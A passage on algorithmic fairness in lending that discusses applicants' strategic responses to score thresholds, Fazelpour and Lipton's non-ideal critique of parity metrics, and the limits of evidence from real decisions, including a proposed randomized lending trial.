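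### Applicants who respond to the threshold

Rejected applicants often try to improve their chances, for instance by retaking a test or opening another credit line. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, showed that this can cost the disadvantaged group more even when a classifier selects both groups at equal rates. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35, the lender in the example refuses 40 people from each group. Those from group A need to raise their scores by 0.35 on average and those from group B by 0.15. But if the same improvement costs members of group B three times as much, perhaps because they have less money to spare, their average cost is higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.35.

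The cost gap can also arise when improvement costs everyone the same, if one group's refused members are further below their threshold. Keswani and Celis therefore limit the difference in costs when they train the classifier. In their experiments on credit scores and on the Adult dataset, this reduced the minority group's costs. A lender would first need to estimate what improvement costs each group, which is much harder than counting acceptances.

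People can respond to a classifier in ways that change their score without changing their risk. Keswani and Celis describe two people with the same income, debts and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 government payment. One uses all of it to pay off credit card debt, while the other saves half and ends up with a lower credit score, although both are about equally likely to repay a loan. If one group knows more about such tactics or can better afford them, its members gain an advantage that the original data didn't show. Keswani and Celis cite work by Estornell and colleagues in which classifiers trained for parity became less fair than unconstrained ones once people had adapted to them.

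### Treating the gap instead of its cause

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) compares fairness metrics with ideal theory in political philosophy, which describes a just world and judges the real one by how far it falls short. Similarly, a designer who uses a parity metric imagines a fair world in which the groups' rates are equal, then adjusts the classifier to close the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton object that this ignores what caused the gap, what the adjustment will do and who is responsible for putting things right.

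In the lending example, the 30-point gap in acceptance rates could have several causes. The lender's records might understate group B's repayments, employers might pay group B less, or the lender might advertise to good risks in group A but not in group B. The same value of t would close the gap whatever the cause. Correcting the records would solve the first problem, and changing the advertising would solve the third. If the cause is low pay, a loan the borrower can't repay makes things worse, and a subsidy or a lower interest rate might do more good. Such a borrower may have a strong claim to help, though not necessarily from this lender.

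Unjust decisions can also satisfy parity. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts. The judge treats all groups equally but violates every defendant's right to proper consideration.

A defender of group-specific costs can answer that lenders have to decide about today's applicants and can't wait for wages to become equal. The non-ideal approach that Fazelpour and Lipton prefer allows for this. It treats an ideal such as parity as a hypothesis about what might solve a problem, which people revise if it doesn't work. A lender could then lower a threshold as long as it checked what happened to the borrowers and was prepared to change course.

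### Evidence from real decisions

Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues, and Keswani and Celis used existing datasets and assumptions about how people's scores or behaviour would change. None of them followed real applicants after an organization changed its thresholds. Their results therefore can't show how often lower thresholds have helped or harmed actual borrowers, employees or patients. Liu and colleagues mention a large social-science literature on affirmative action, including studies of medical schools and companies, but those programmes differ from a shifted threshold on a calibrated score.

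Ordinary lending records don't show what would have happened to the people a lender refused if they had received loans. A lender could find out by lending to a random selection of applicants just below its threshold and comparing their finances with those of the rest two years later. With the gains and losses that Liu and colleagues assumed, a trial with 500 borrowers would measure the average effect on credit scores with a standard error of about 5 points. Such a trial would easily detect a fall of 60 points among people with a repayment probability of 0.4, but not a rise of 7.5 points among people with a probability of 0.7.

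Random decisions can also be wrong in themselves, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' example of deciding bail by tossing a coin. The objection is weaker for small loans to people close to the threshold, because the lender is nearly indifferent between approving and rejecting them, though some would still end up with debts they couldn't repay.
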